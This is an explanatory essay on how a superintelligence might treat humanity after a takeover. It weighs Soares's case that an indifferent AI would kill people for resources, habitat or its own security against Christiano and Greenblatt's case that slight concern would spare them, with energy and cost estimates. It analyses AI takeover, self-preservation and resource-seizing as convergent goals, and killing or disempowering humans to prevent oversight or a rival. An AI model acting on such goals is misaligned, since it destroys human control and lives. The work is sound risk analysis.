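# Would a superintelligence use humans as raw material or keep them as pets?

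## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and humanity as a whole, at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Writers on AI have argued for decades about how it would treat people who could no longer control it. Some expect it to destroy humanity without hostility, because it would have other uses for the planet and everything on it. Others expect it to leave people alone, trade with them, or keep them roughly as people keep animals. The images of humans as raw material and as pets come from two sentences printed 38 years apart, and people on both sides still use them.

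### Where the two images come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, wrote the better known of the two. The AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you ...". The line seems to have first appeared in print in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter is older than the book, since a Korean translation bears a draft date of 31 August 2006 and Yudkowsky (2007) put a draft on his website.

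In the passage around this well-known sentence, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI already has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He argues that this kills us unless the AI considers what will happen to living things when it chooses the new arrangement. The claim therefore assumes a very powerful technology and concerns the solar system's matter in general. It does not single out human bodies as valuable material, though the line can sound that way when quoted alone.

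Yudkowsky later put the idea in economic terms, in a short list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted and answered in a blog post (Caplan, 2016). His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI has nothing against you, but leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it could have made from your atoms. This is the better of the two statements because it applies to I-beams and bodies alike. Human atoms don't need to be special for the argument to hold, as long as they have some other use.

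The pet image is older. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a feature about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, published in the 20 November issue of *Life* (Life, 1970). Darrach also asked AI researchers what would come next. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, told him that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only at the machines' sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

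Minsky's worry, as Darrach reports it, was that a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences might come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Switching it off would be no remedy, because Minsky thought that would be like cutting off a country's food supply, and it would leave America at the mercy of the Russians, who were only about three years behind. Darrach adds that the computer would not need to be malicious, since a machine that could write its own programs might write one that overrode its ethical instructions. The 1970 article therefore already contained the idea that a machine could harm people without hating them. It also presented life as a pet as the lucky outcome, which is easy to forget when the line is repeated as a joke.

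The quotation is safer to use as an image than as evidence of what Minsky believed, because it rests on Darrach's account of a conversation and it is unclear whether Minsky ever accepted it as his. Darrach was not a very careful reporter and, for example, gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also reports Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, which other researchers told Darrach was somewhat wishful. A 2001 article in American Heritage credits Minsky with a different remark about pets.

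### Goals and indifference

Both images depend on a distinction between terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with another goal. Suppose a builder wants a house for its own sake. She also wants a trench for the foundations, but only because the house needs one. An anthill is where the trench must go, so she digs through it. She has nothing against ants, and would have left them alone if they had nested a few metres away.

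An AI is indifferent to humans, as a builder is to ants, if it gives their survival and welfare no weight, for or against, among its terminal goals. Let G stand for how well a plan serves the AI's main goal, and H for how well humans fare under that plan. Suppose the AI chooses the plan with the highest value of G + wH, where w is the weight it gives to H. If w is negative, the AI hates humans. If w is zero, it is indifferent, and it will choose a plan with even a slightly higher G whatever happens to H. If w is very small but above zero, it is slightly concerned about humans, and would give up some G to spare them if the sacrifice was small enough. Real systems may not have goals that fit this formula, but much of the dispute is about the difference between a w of zero and a w just above zero.

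An AI that is indifferent to people in this sense can still pay attention to them. A builder who cares nothing for insects still looks hard for termites, because termites eat houses. An indifferent AI could likewise study people closely, protect them or bargain with them for as long as they affected something it wanted. It would have no reason to continue once they stopped mattering to its goals.

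### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal (he writes "final goal"), so intelligence alone would not necessarily make a machine care about people. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill, he argues, and use it to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom gives a similar answer to the objection that moral truths would motivate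 any fully rational mind. Perhaps they would, but a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those truths.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds people are likely to build. Bostrom allows small exceptions even to that claim. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Separately, he thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be technically easier to make than one that values human welfare. He also notes that an upload, a digital emulation of a particular person's brain, might inherit that person's motives. Caplan readily agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice". Someone can accept that and still think the AIs people actually make will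 care about humans a little.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different terminal goals would share instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and removing threats. It could help predict a superintelligence's conduct even if the superintelligence could want almost anything. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out an early version in two 2008 papers that Bostrom calls pioneering. Omohundro wrote of basic "drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems would show unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom kept the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out tax returns, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of those aims.

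Bostrom lists five convergent goals that make an agent more likely to get what it wants: continuing to exist, keeping its present terminal goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. The goal of having more resources matters most for the question of raw material. With mature technology, Bostrom argues, an agent can use matter and energy to serve nearly any goal, whether by running more computers, building backups or strengthening defences. Even a goal that sounds modest may not limit the resources an agent uses. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there really were 32. It would keep checking only if this didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about and it expected no other action to achieve more.

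Bostrom states the thesis with qualifications that shorter versions often omit. The convergent goals are ones that *many* intelligent agents would *likely* pursue, across a wide range of goals and situations. An agent that can't easily collect resources may find it not worth the effort, and rival superintelligences complicate the analysis in ways he admits no one fully understands. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much wider public. Critics have since attacked the second harder than the first, mostly over whether an agent that benefits from more resources would therefore take everything.

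### Five different fates

Even people who accept both theses may have any of at least five outcomes in mind when they talk about what a superintelligence would do to humanity.

The AI could kill people for materials by taking apart the surface of the Earth, including human bodies, and building with the matter. This is the most literal reading of the atoms sentence. Human bodies hold only a minute part of the planet's matter, so people would die almost entirely because the AI was taking everything, rather than because it had singled them out.

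A superintelligence could also kill humans as a side effect, without using their bodies. Its factories might heat the oceans, or its solar collectors might block the sunlight that crops need. The ants in the anthill comparison die this way, since the builder doesn't use them as material. The comparison therefore fits this outcome better than it fits the use of humans as raw material, which is what Yudkowsky's sentence brings to mind. His argument in the 2008 chapter covers both outcomes.

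Killing people as a threat differs from the earlier cases because the AI acts against them on purpose. Bostrom separates this motive from the first, using people as resources, in a footnote saying that humans might be threats but "certainly constitute physical resources". The strength of this motive depends on what people can still do. A population with no hope of winning a war might still damage important machinery or build a second superintelligence with other goals. The danger from this motive is probably greatest early on, while the AI's position is still insecure.

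In other outcomes, people live. The AI could keep them under its control as pets, workers, prisoners or specimens. Or it could leave them alone with a small share of resources, such as the Earth and enough sunlight to live by, and take the rest of the solar system. Daily life might be very different in these two cases, but both would be forms of disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. An AI might also kill most people during a struggle for power and then keep or ignore the rest.

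These outcomes should be considered separately because an argument against one may not apply to another. If asteroids are an easier source of metal than cities, the first outcome is less likely, but people could still die because the AI's activities boil the oceans. A simple and reliable way to disarm humans would give the AI less reason to kill them as a threat, but it would also make it easier to keep them as captives.

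### The question and who answers it

The question is what would happen to humans if there were a superintelligence they could not stop. It leaves aside whether anyone will build such a machine, how soon, and whether its developers could give it the goals they intended. It assumes that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their developers' intentions, has happened or could happen whenever the AI chose. Someone who thinks all of this very unlikely can still have a view on what would follow.

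Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of extinction warnings, argues that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate, so a superintelligence might never want what humans have. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who work on law and philosophy, argue that AIs with the right to own property and make contracts could gain more from trade with humans than from conflict. Minsky, if Darrach quoted him correctly, thought that life as pets was the best people could hope for once they had lost control. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, both AI safety researchers, think that an AI may well care about humans slightly, and that this would be enough for it to spare them, because doing so would use so little of its resources. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect everyone to die. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It,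 Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to any problem it might have.

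## The case that indifference is enough to kill us

Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for people who accept that a superintelligence might be indifferent to humans but expect it to leave us alone. He argues that a powerful AI with no concern for people would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth, because several things it would benefit from doing would also kill us. He later added a note clarifying that this applies only to a truly indifferent AI. He agrees that to conclude we will probably all die, one must also show that an AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

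Even some of Yudkowsky's critics accept the argument with that limit. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, but in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he grants that everyone would die if the AIs had effectively all power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. He thinks most would die as a by-product of industrial expansion. Some of the reasons people give for the argument are much weaker than others, though, and one of the weakest is the one Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms brings to mind, that AIs would kill people to use their bodies as raw material.

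### Taking whatever is worth collecting

Soares starts with an agent that can achieve its goals better with more resources. Such an agent will take any resource that is worth the effort of collecting. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them, so an AI could burn them to do whatever it was already doing slightly better or faster.

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would consume the biosphere if it held more energy than it took to extract, because a plan that included the biosphere would then score slightly higher. People often reply that the energy on Earth is trivial compared with what the Sun and the asteroids could supply, but he thinks this is the wrong comparison because the AI can take both.

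Even a small amount of energy could be worth having early. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many of them as possible would lose some by waiting. Soares suggests that extra energy could speed up its thinking, engineering or probes, letting it reach a few galaxies it would otherwise miss.

Whether something is worth collecting depends partly on what else the AI's machines could do. An AI with only a thousand robots would send them where they were most useful, and that might not be a forest. But machines that can build more machines would soon end the shortage, and an AI that starts on Earth has the forest close at hand. Scarce machinery would therefore affect when the AI harvested the biosphere more than whether it did.

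In this scenario, the AI could kill people to use their matter, to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or as a side effect of projects that destroy their habitat. Soares says the result is overdetermined, meaning any one of these would be enough.

### A model of an agent that strips a region it doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* presents a mathematical version of the argument, and describes earlier arguments for instrumental convergence as compelling but mostly philosophical. Its model divides a world into regions, and the agent is indifferent to what happens in one of them. The agent strips that region of resources anyway, because it can use them in the regions it does care about. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote the paper with contributions from Soares, according to the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *New paper* (2015).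 Soares was then MIRI's executive director, and Yudkowsky also works there.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the world consists of a workshop and a garden. The agent wants paperclips, and the garden's state doesn't affect its score. It starts with 100 units of energy, and each paperclip takes one unit to make. Stripping the garden uses 5 units of energy and yields 20. The agent strips the garden because it can then make 115 paperclips instead of 100.

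If we add a quarry that takes 50 units to strip and yields 10,000, the agent can make 10,050 paperclips from the quarry alone, or 10,065 from the quarry and the garden together. The garden now accounts for only about 0.15% of the total, but the agent still makes more paperclips by taking it. Soares makes the same point about the Sun and the biosphere.

The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can save the garden:

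- The garden has to count for exactly nothing. If the agent valued it at even 16 paperclips, it would leave it alone.
- Stripping the garden has to produce a net gain after every cost, including the cost of dealing with anyone who defends it.
- The agent must be able to move what it takes to somewhere useful.
- More resources must always improve the agent's score. An agent that wanted 100 paperclips and nothing else would have no use for the other 15.
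- The agent has to find the best plan and carry it out. A real system might miss a gain this small, or not bother with it.
- Nobody can offer the agent more than 15 units to spare the garden, or threaten to cost it more than that.

Later sections discuss most of these. The model shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which is useful because people often dispute even that, but it can't show that a real AI would satisfy them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad examines how much this work and several other "power-seeking theorems" bear on the danger from real AI systems and, as his title suggests, has doubts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses work by the philosopher Gallow, who makes a related objection. He argues that if you pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental convergence only biases the agent towards certain choices, such as those that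 keep more options open, and doesn't guarantee that it will make them.

### What living things are worth as fuel

To explain why a superintelligence might take the biosphere, Soares says that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day. He says he is giving the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years, though it is easy to redo.

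A widely used estimate is that all living matter on Earth contains about 550 gigatonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 20 million joules per kilogram when burned, or about 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon. Burning every living thing would therefore release about 2.2 × 10²² joules, minus the energy needed to dry it all first. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.5 × 10²² joules a day. Burning the whole biosphere would therefore release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in a day and a half, so Soares's ratio for the planet as a whole is about 1.5 rather than ten.

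His figure is much closer to correct for land alone. Nearly all living matter is on land, and spreading the total energy in living matter over the land area gives about 150 million joules per square metre. A typical square metre of ground receives only about 16 million joules of sunlight a day, because the atmosphere reflects and absorbs some of it, and night and slanting light reduce the average further. The stored energy is therefore about nine times the daily sunlight. Soares may have been remembering a calculation of this kind.

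Human bodies contain about one part in 7,600 of the energy in the biosphere. Eight billion people with an average mass of 50 kg, about 18% of it carbon, contain roughly 0.07 gigatonnes of carbon, which would release about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ joules at the same rate. The table shows how long three other sources would take to supply that much energy, starting with humanity's present energy use of about 20 trillion watts.

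| Fuel | Humanity's present energy use | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living matter | 35 years | 35 hours | 57 microseconds |
| All human bodies | 40 hours | 17 seconds | 8 nanoseconds |

The biosphere's value as fuel depends on when the AI considers burning it. If the AI runs on something like today's power stations, 35 years of energy is a lot, at least if collecting and burning the biosphere takes little effort. Once the AI has surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would gather the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares's argument works in both cases, because it requires only that the AI gain something, but the energy would noticeably affect the AI's plans only in the early case.

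Even then, the ground under a forest could soon be worth more than the forest. Solar panels that turn 20% of the light into electricity would produce about 3.2 million joules a day from an average square metre of land. Within seven weeks, they would produce more energy than burning the plants on that land would release, and they would keep producing it. An AI clearing land for panels would destroy the plants even if it didn't burn them.

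The value of human bodies as raw material adds almost nothing to the case. A body uses about 100 watts to stay alive, so burning everyone would release only as much energy as they use in six weeks. The AI would save far more energy by no longer feeding them. Bodies are also a poor source of building material. All of humanity has a mass of about 4 × 10¹¹ kg, roughly one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's, and the carbon dioxide in the air contains thousands of times as much carbon as human bodies do. If the AI could convert matter completely into energy, human bodies would supply about a minute and a half of the Sun's output, but it could get the same amount from an equal mass of gravel without having to overcome human resistance.

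An AI that took apart the whole planet would still use our atoms along with the rest, but we would already be dead by the time it had dismantled the ground and the air.

### How people would lose their habitat

Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares in the comments, thinks ordinary industrial growth is more likely to kill us than a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. He finds it more plausible, and far more important, that the by-products of very fast industrialisation would wreck the Earth's climate.

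A waste heat calculation supports him. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, around 6,000 times the power humanity uses, so the direct heat from our machines hardly affects the global climate today. If an AI's industry ran on fusion, or on power beamed down from space, and used 500 times as much energy as we do (about nine doublings), its waste heat would equal about 8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by about 5 °C, even without the feedbacks that usually make warming worse. After four more doublings, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by something like 60 °C.

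An AI whose industry doubled every year would reach the second figure in 13 years. It might not care about the climate, since it could build machines that work well at temperatures that kill people. Solar panels on the ground would be less of a problem, because most of the heat they give off would have arrived as sunlight anyway, but land is limited.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They suggest that an AI that starts out on Earth would boil off the oceans by using them to cool its computers. Heating and evaporating all of the roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in nearly 700 years. To do it in a reasonable time, an AI would need fusion on a huge scale or energy from space. The oceans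 would therefore boil late in the process. Crops would fail and people would die of heat long before then, so the argument holds even if the oceans never boil.

Blocking the Sun would also kill us. Soares says that the biosphere would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun or torn it apart. The supplement describes the opposite danger, that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Both are possible because the outcome depends on where the heat goes. A swarm that uses sunlight for computing has to release nearly all of that energy as heat. If the collectors sat inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared that plants can't use. The Earth would freeze if the AI sent the heat elsewhere and cook if it sent too much this way, and crops would fail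 in all three cases.

Of the three ways we could die in Soares's argument, loss of habitat is the strongest case. It requires only that the AI build on a large enough scale without trying to limit the harm, which is how people have driven many species to extinction. The AI would not need to fear humans or have any particular use for their bodies.

### The objection that the solar system is large

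One objection is that the Earth is such a small part of the solar system that an AI might have no use for it. Yudkowsky attributes this to effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He answers it in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which first appeared as a series of Twitter posts.

The share of sunlight at stake is easy to derive. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches us it has spread over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The area of that sphere is 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. Dividing the second by the first gives the Earth's share:

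πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6.37 million metres and d at 149.6 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he took from OpenAI's o1 model, is correct. The book's supplement also gives one part in 2.2 billion, but the percentage beside it is a hundred times too large.

Yudkowsky then applies the same share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but you can't expect him to do it just because he is rich. He might spend it on an expensive cookie or something else, but only if he wanted it. In the same way, an AI that left a hole in its Dyson swarm would have slightly less energy for its other goals. The loss would be small because the solar system is so large, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to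 accept it.

This is a good answer to the objection as he states it. But Arnault leaves you no worse off by keeping his $77, while an AI that blocked the sunlight would take away something you already had. Most people see a large moral difference between not giving something and taking it away. An indifferent AI would have no reason to care about that difference, so the argument still holds, but the comparison makes the AI's behaviour sound much more ordinary than it would be.

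The true price of sparing the Earth could also be higher or lower than $77. According to the supplement, a gap in a Dyson swarm would be awkward to maintain, because collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth and would keep drifting into the gap. A collector at Mercury's distance, for example, would pass between the Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, unless the AI tilted its orbit or turned it edge-on each time.

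The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth, because the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth. A hole at Mercury's distance would need a radius of about 430,000 km to avoid blocking any of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. About 14 millionths of the Sun's light would escape through it, and nearly all of that would miss the Earth. On Yudkowsky's scale, losing that light would cost $2.3 million. An AI could recover most of it by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that missed, which would reduce the total towards $77 plus the cost of the extra engineering.

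Keeping people alive without keeping the Earth as it is would take far less power. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, though growing food and running shelters would multiply that. 800 gigawatts is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's money is less than a twentieth of a cent. The 800-gigawatt figure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who know how small it is but argue that the AI would still spend the power on something else unless it cared about our survival, or its consequences, more than any other use of 800 gigawatts. They add that most people could easily afford to supply the nearest anthill with sugar but don't.

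It therefore makes no difference to an indifferent AI that sparing us would take few of its resources, though this would matter a great deal to an AI that cared about us slightly. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this when he writes that the Arnault example depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to".

### Removing people who could build a rival

Soares's last reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Even if humanity alone had no chance against the AI, a second superintelligence could be a serious competitor. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take us apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever we built next.

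This reason applies even to an AI that wanted only a modest amount of matter and energy, because it would still want to keep them and a rival could take them away. *The Veto Variable* similarly treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that wiping out humanity might be the most efficient way to keep people from opposing the AI, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing him. The paper offers this only to illustrate an argument and takes no position on whether it is true.

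In a footnote, Soares considers whether an AI could jail people instead of killing them. It would have to detect and shut down every attempt to build a competitor, while clever people tried to evade its surveillance. He thinks killing them sounds much easier.

Another commenter on the post replied that the AI could guard people with far less than a trillionth of its resources. It could assign several superintelligent police to every human without using much energy compared with what the humans use to stay alive. The guards would be more copies of the minds and robots that the AI was already using everywhere else. Christiano makes much the same point about an advanced civilisation, which he thinks could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

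A trillionth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, is about 48,000 watts each, or 480 times what a human body uses. An AI that controls the Sun's energy should be able to do a lot of guarding with that much power. People watched this closely probably couldn't secretly assemble the chips, power and expertise needed for another superintelligence. The AI could make this even harder by taking away the chip factories and data centres while leaving the people alive.

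An AI that had only just taken over would have far less energy to spare. If it had only as much power as humanity uses today, it would have about 2,500 watts per person. Guards that needed 300 watts per person, three times what a person's own body uses, would take up 12% of that supply when the AI most needed energy for growth. It might not have enough robots to guard anyone, either, and people would still have weapons and know how the power grid worked. Christiano agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, though he thinks this advantage would be negligible for a very powerful one. But a failed attempt could unite people against a weak AI, and Greenblatt notes that an AI might want to keep some human allies during the transition.

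No one knows how long an AI would remain strong enough to attack people but too weak to keep them safely under guard. If that period lasted only a few weeks, the AI might never need to kill anyone for its own safety, but if it lasted years, killing would look useful much more often.

People's reaction to losing their habitat could restore the AI's motive to kill them. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks it unlikely that humans would die passively as a side effect of industry. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would resist desperately, and that they would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or be exterminated as a threat. This seems right if people can see what is coming and can still fight. It applies much less to an AI that has already disarmed everyone. Levin recognises this, saying that passive, incidental deaths would require people to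 lose all their power almost instantly.

The reply about guarding works well against the version of Soares's argument in which even an AI with a slight wish to spare us would have to kill us to be safe. It works less well against his main claim, because an AI with no such wish would compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them. A machine powerful enough to guard everyone with almost no effort could probably kill everyone just as easily, and guarding would keep using energy for as long as there were people to watch.

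## The case that slight concern for humans would save them

Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom on the ethics of digital minds, accept that full indifference to humans would be fatal. But they think keeping people alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a tiny preference for doing so would be enough to save them. Christiano, replying to Soares, called this the crux of the issue and asked him to discuss it in numbers. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing everyone.

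Shulman objected to Soares discussing only AIs that are indifferent to humans. He wrote that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain would mislead them if keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI's resources that survival is likely.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

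An AI that can travel between galaxies would lose almost nothing by leaving humanity the solar system, and slightly more by delaying its departure by a second. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates how much a civilisation could still reach before cosmic expansion carries the rest away. At the speed of light, it could reach about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Leaving humanity the whole solar system for ever would mean giving up one of those stars, while by Ord's reckoning each second of delay would put thousands out of reach.

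The yearly loss follows from the size of the reachable region, a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Measured against the galaxies in it, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Slower probes would reach far fewer galaxies, but he finds that delay reduces the number by nearly the same proportion at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

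These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord warns that the limits may not hold if that model is wrong. The figures also leave out the starlight that goes uncollected during the delay, but that loss is at most about the same size. The Sun, for example, has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so a year of its light is again about one part in 5 billion.

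Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research notes, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. The table shows what share of its potential resources an AI would lose to delays of different lengths, and what the same share of humanity's yearly income would be, taking that income as $100 trillion.

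| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Same share of humanity's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | $20,000 |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | $1,700 |
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | $55 |
| One hour | 1 part in 44 trillion | $2 |

Greenblatt says that the delay would probably lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The calculation supports his estimate, since a year's delay would lose them a fifth of a billionth and a month's delay a sixtieth of a billionth.

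The length of the delay is much less certain than the loss from each year of it, and neither man derives his estimate. A simple model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of the length. Once waste heat from the AI's industry began to harm the climate, about four more doublings of that industry on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable. Suppose the AI did those four doublings in space instead, where industry grew half as fast. The delay would then be four times as long as one doubling takes on Earth. If industry on Earth doubled every week, the delay would be about a month. If it doubled once a year, the delay would be four years, which is longer than either man expects, but the AI would still lose less than a billionth of what it could otherwise obtain.

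### How slight the concern could be

An AI that didn't care enough to preserve the Earth might still save people in a way that used fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving the environment would be the most resource-intensive way to keep people alive, though it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would use less if it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere but kept people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and keeping only uploads would use even less, perhaps a trillionth of its resources or under.

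An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for us would accept a delay of a little under two days. It would therefore not wait a month to protect the climate, but it might store our minds. Christiano similarly doesn't think humans would have to die at all if an AI gave a billionth of its resources to helping weaker creatures, but he accepts that at a trillionth, being stored and run later is a real possibility. Many people would call that death. Greenblatt does too, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

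Both men measure concern as a share of the AI's resources, which makes it look smaller than it might be from the AI's point of view. Suppose instead that the AI adds up everything it values and gives each human life a fixed value. A month's delay would lose the AI at least 17 billion stars, so to accept that delay to spare eight billion people, it would have to value each person as much as the use of two stars. If the reachable universe contains 10²³ stars rather than 10²¹, that figure rises to 200.

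A reader who commented on Redwood Research's notes missed this. In his example, an AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. He concludes that it would slow its industry down to spare us, because eight billion points is far more than the solar system is worth and far less than the reachable universe. But 10²¹ stars are worth 10²⁴ points to this AI, so it would accept a delay of about 20 minutes at most. It would leave us the Sun if that caused no delay.

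Christiano instead suggests thinking of an AI's preferences as an economy of smaller agents, a few of which are kind, and asking what share they control. If they controlled a billionth of the AI's resources, those agents could spend it on humans no matter how many stars there were. People's charity often works more like this, since someone who gives 1% of her income doesn't usually stop caring about the cause when she gets a raise. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would divide its resources this way or choose whatever gives the highest total value. If it chose by total value, its concern for humans would have to be much stronger than "slight" suggests to save them.

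### When slight concern would not be enough

An AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die if it was impatient. In the table, a galaxy is worth as much to the AI in ten billion years as it is today. Governments often value the benefits of public projects a few per cent less for each year of delay. At a rate of 1% a year, a month's delay would reduce the future's value to the AI by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss of galaxies. Greenblatt accepts that a high discount rate could outweigh slight concern, but he thinks impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from a future it had to wait for and be more willing to accept a deal from humans now.

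Competition between AIs could make an AI give up even more to spare humans. If several AIs were racing to expand and each doubled its industry every week, one that lost four weeks protecting the Earth would end up a sixteenth the size of its rivals. AIs that ignored humans would tend to win, even if all of them would have preferred to spare us. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition matters less, and he needs some other reason to expect a slightly concerned AI to kill everyone.

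An AI that cared slightly about humans might also never get round to saving them. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but have little to do with their other work. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, died out in 2009 after the government approved a captive-breeding rescue too late for anyone to catch any. Greenblatt finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in the same way. A superintelligence running an enormous industrial expansion would probably have attention to spare, and it would find the need to keep people alive hard to overlook while taking over their planet.

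Finally, slight concern would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. If an AI needed to kill people to win, sparing them would mean risking everything rather than giving up a billionth of it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also treats the transition as the main period of danger. It argues that AIs that endorsed human welfare even slightly would probably let people live well on a tiny share of the available resources, though people would never regain control of their future.

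### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano's main reason is that training seems to produce messy preferences. He doubts that most minds want one simple thing, and sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it and that it had dealt with all its life. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one favours humans. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of including some concern for humans, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%.

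The argument that a superintelligence with many messy preferences would probably care at least slightly about people depends on how likely each preference is to involve such concern. If it has a thousand preferences and the chance for each is one in a million, the chance that at least one involves concern for people is only about 0.1%. The preferences also wouldn't really be independent, because the same training would have shaped them all. Having many preferences therefore only helps if minds pick up concern for people fairly often.

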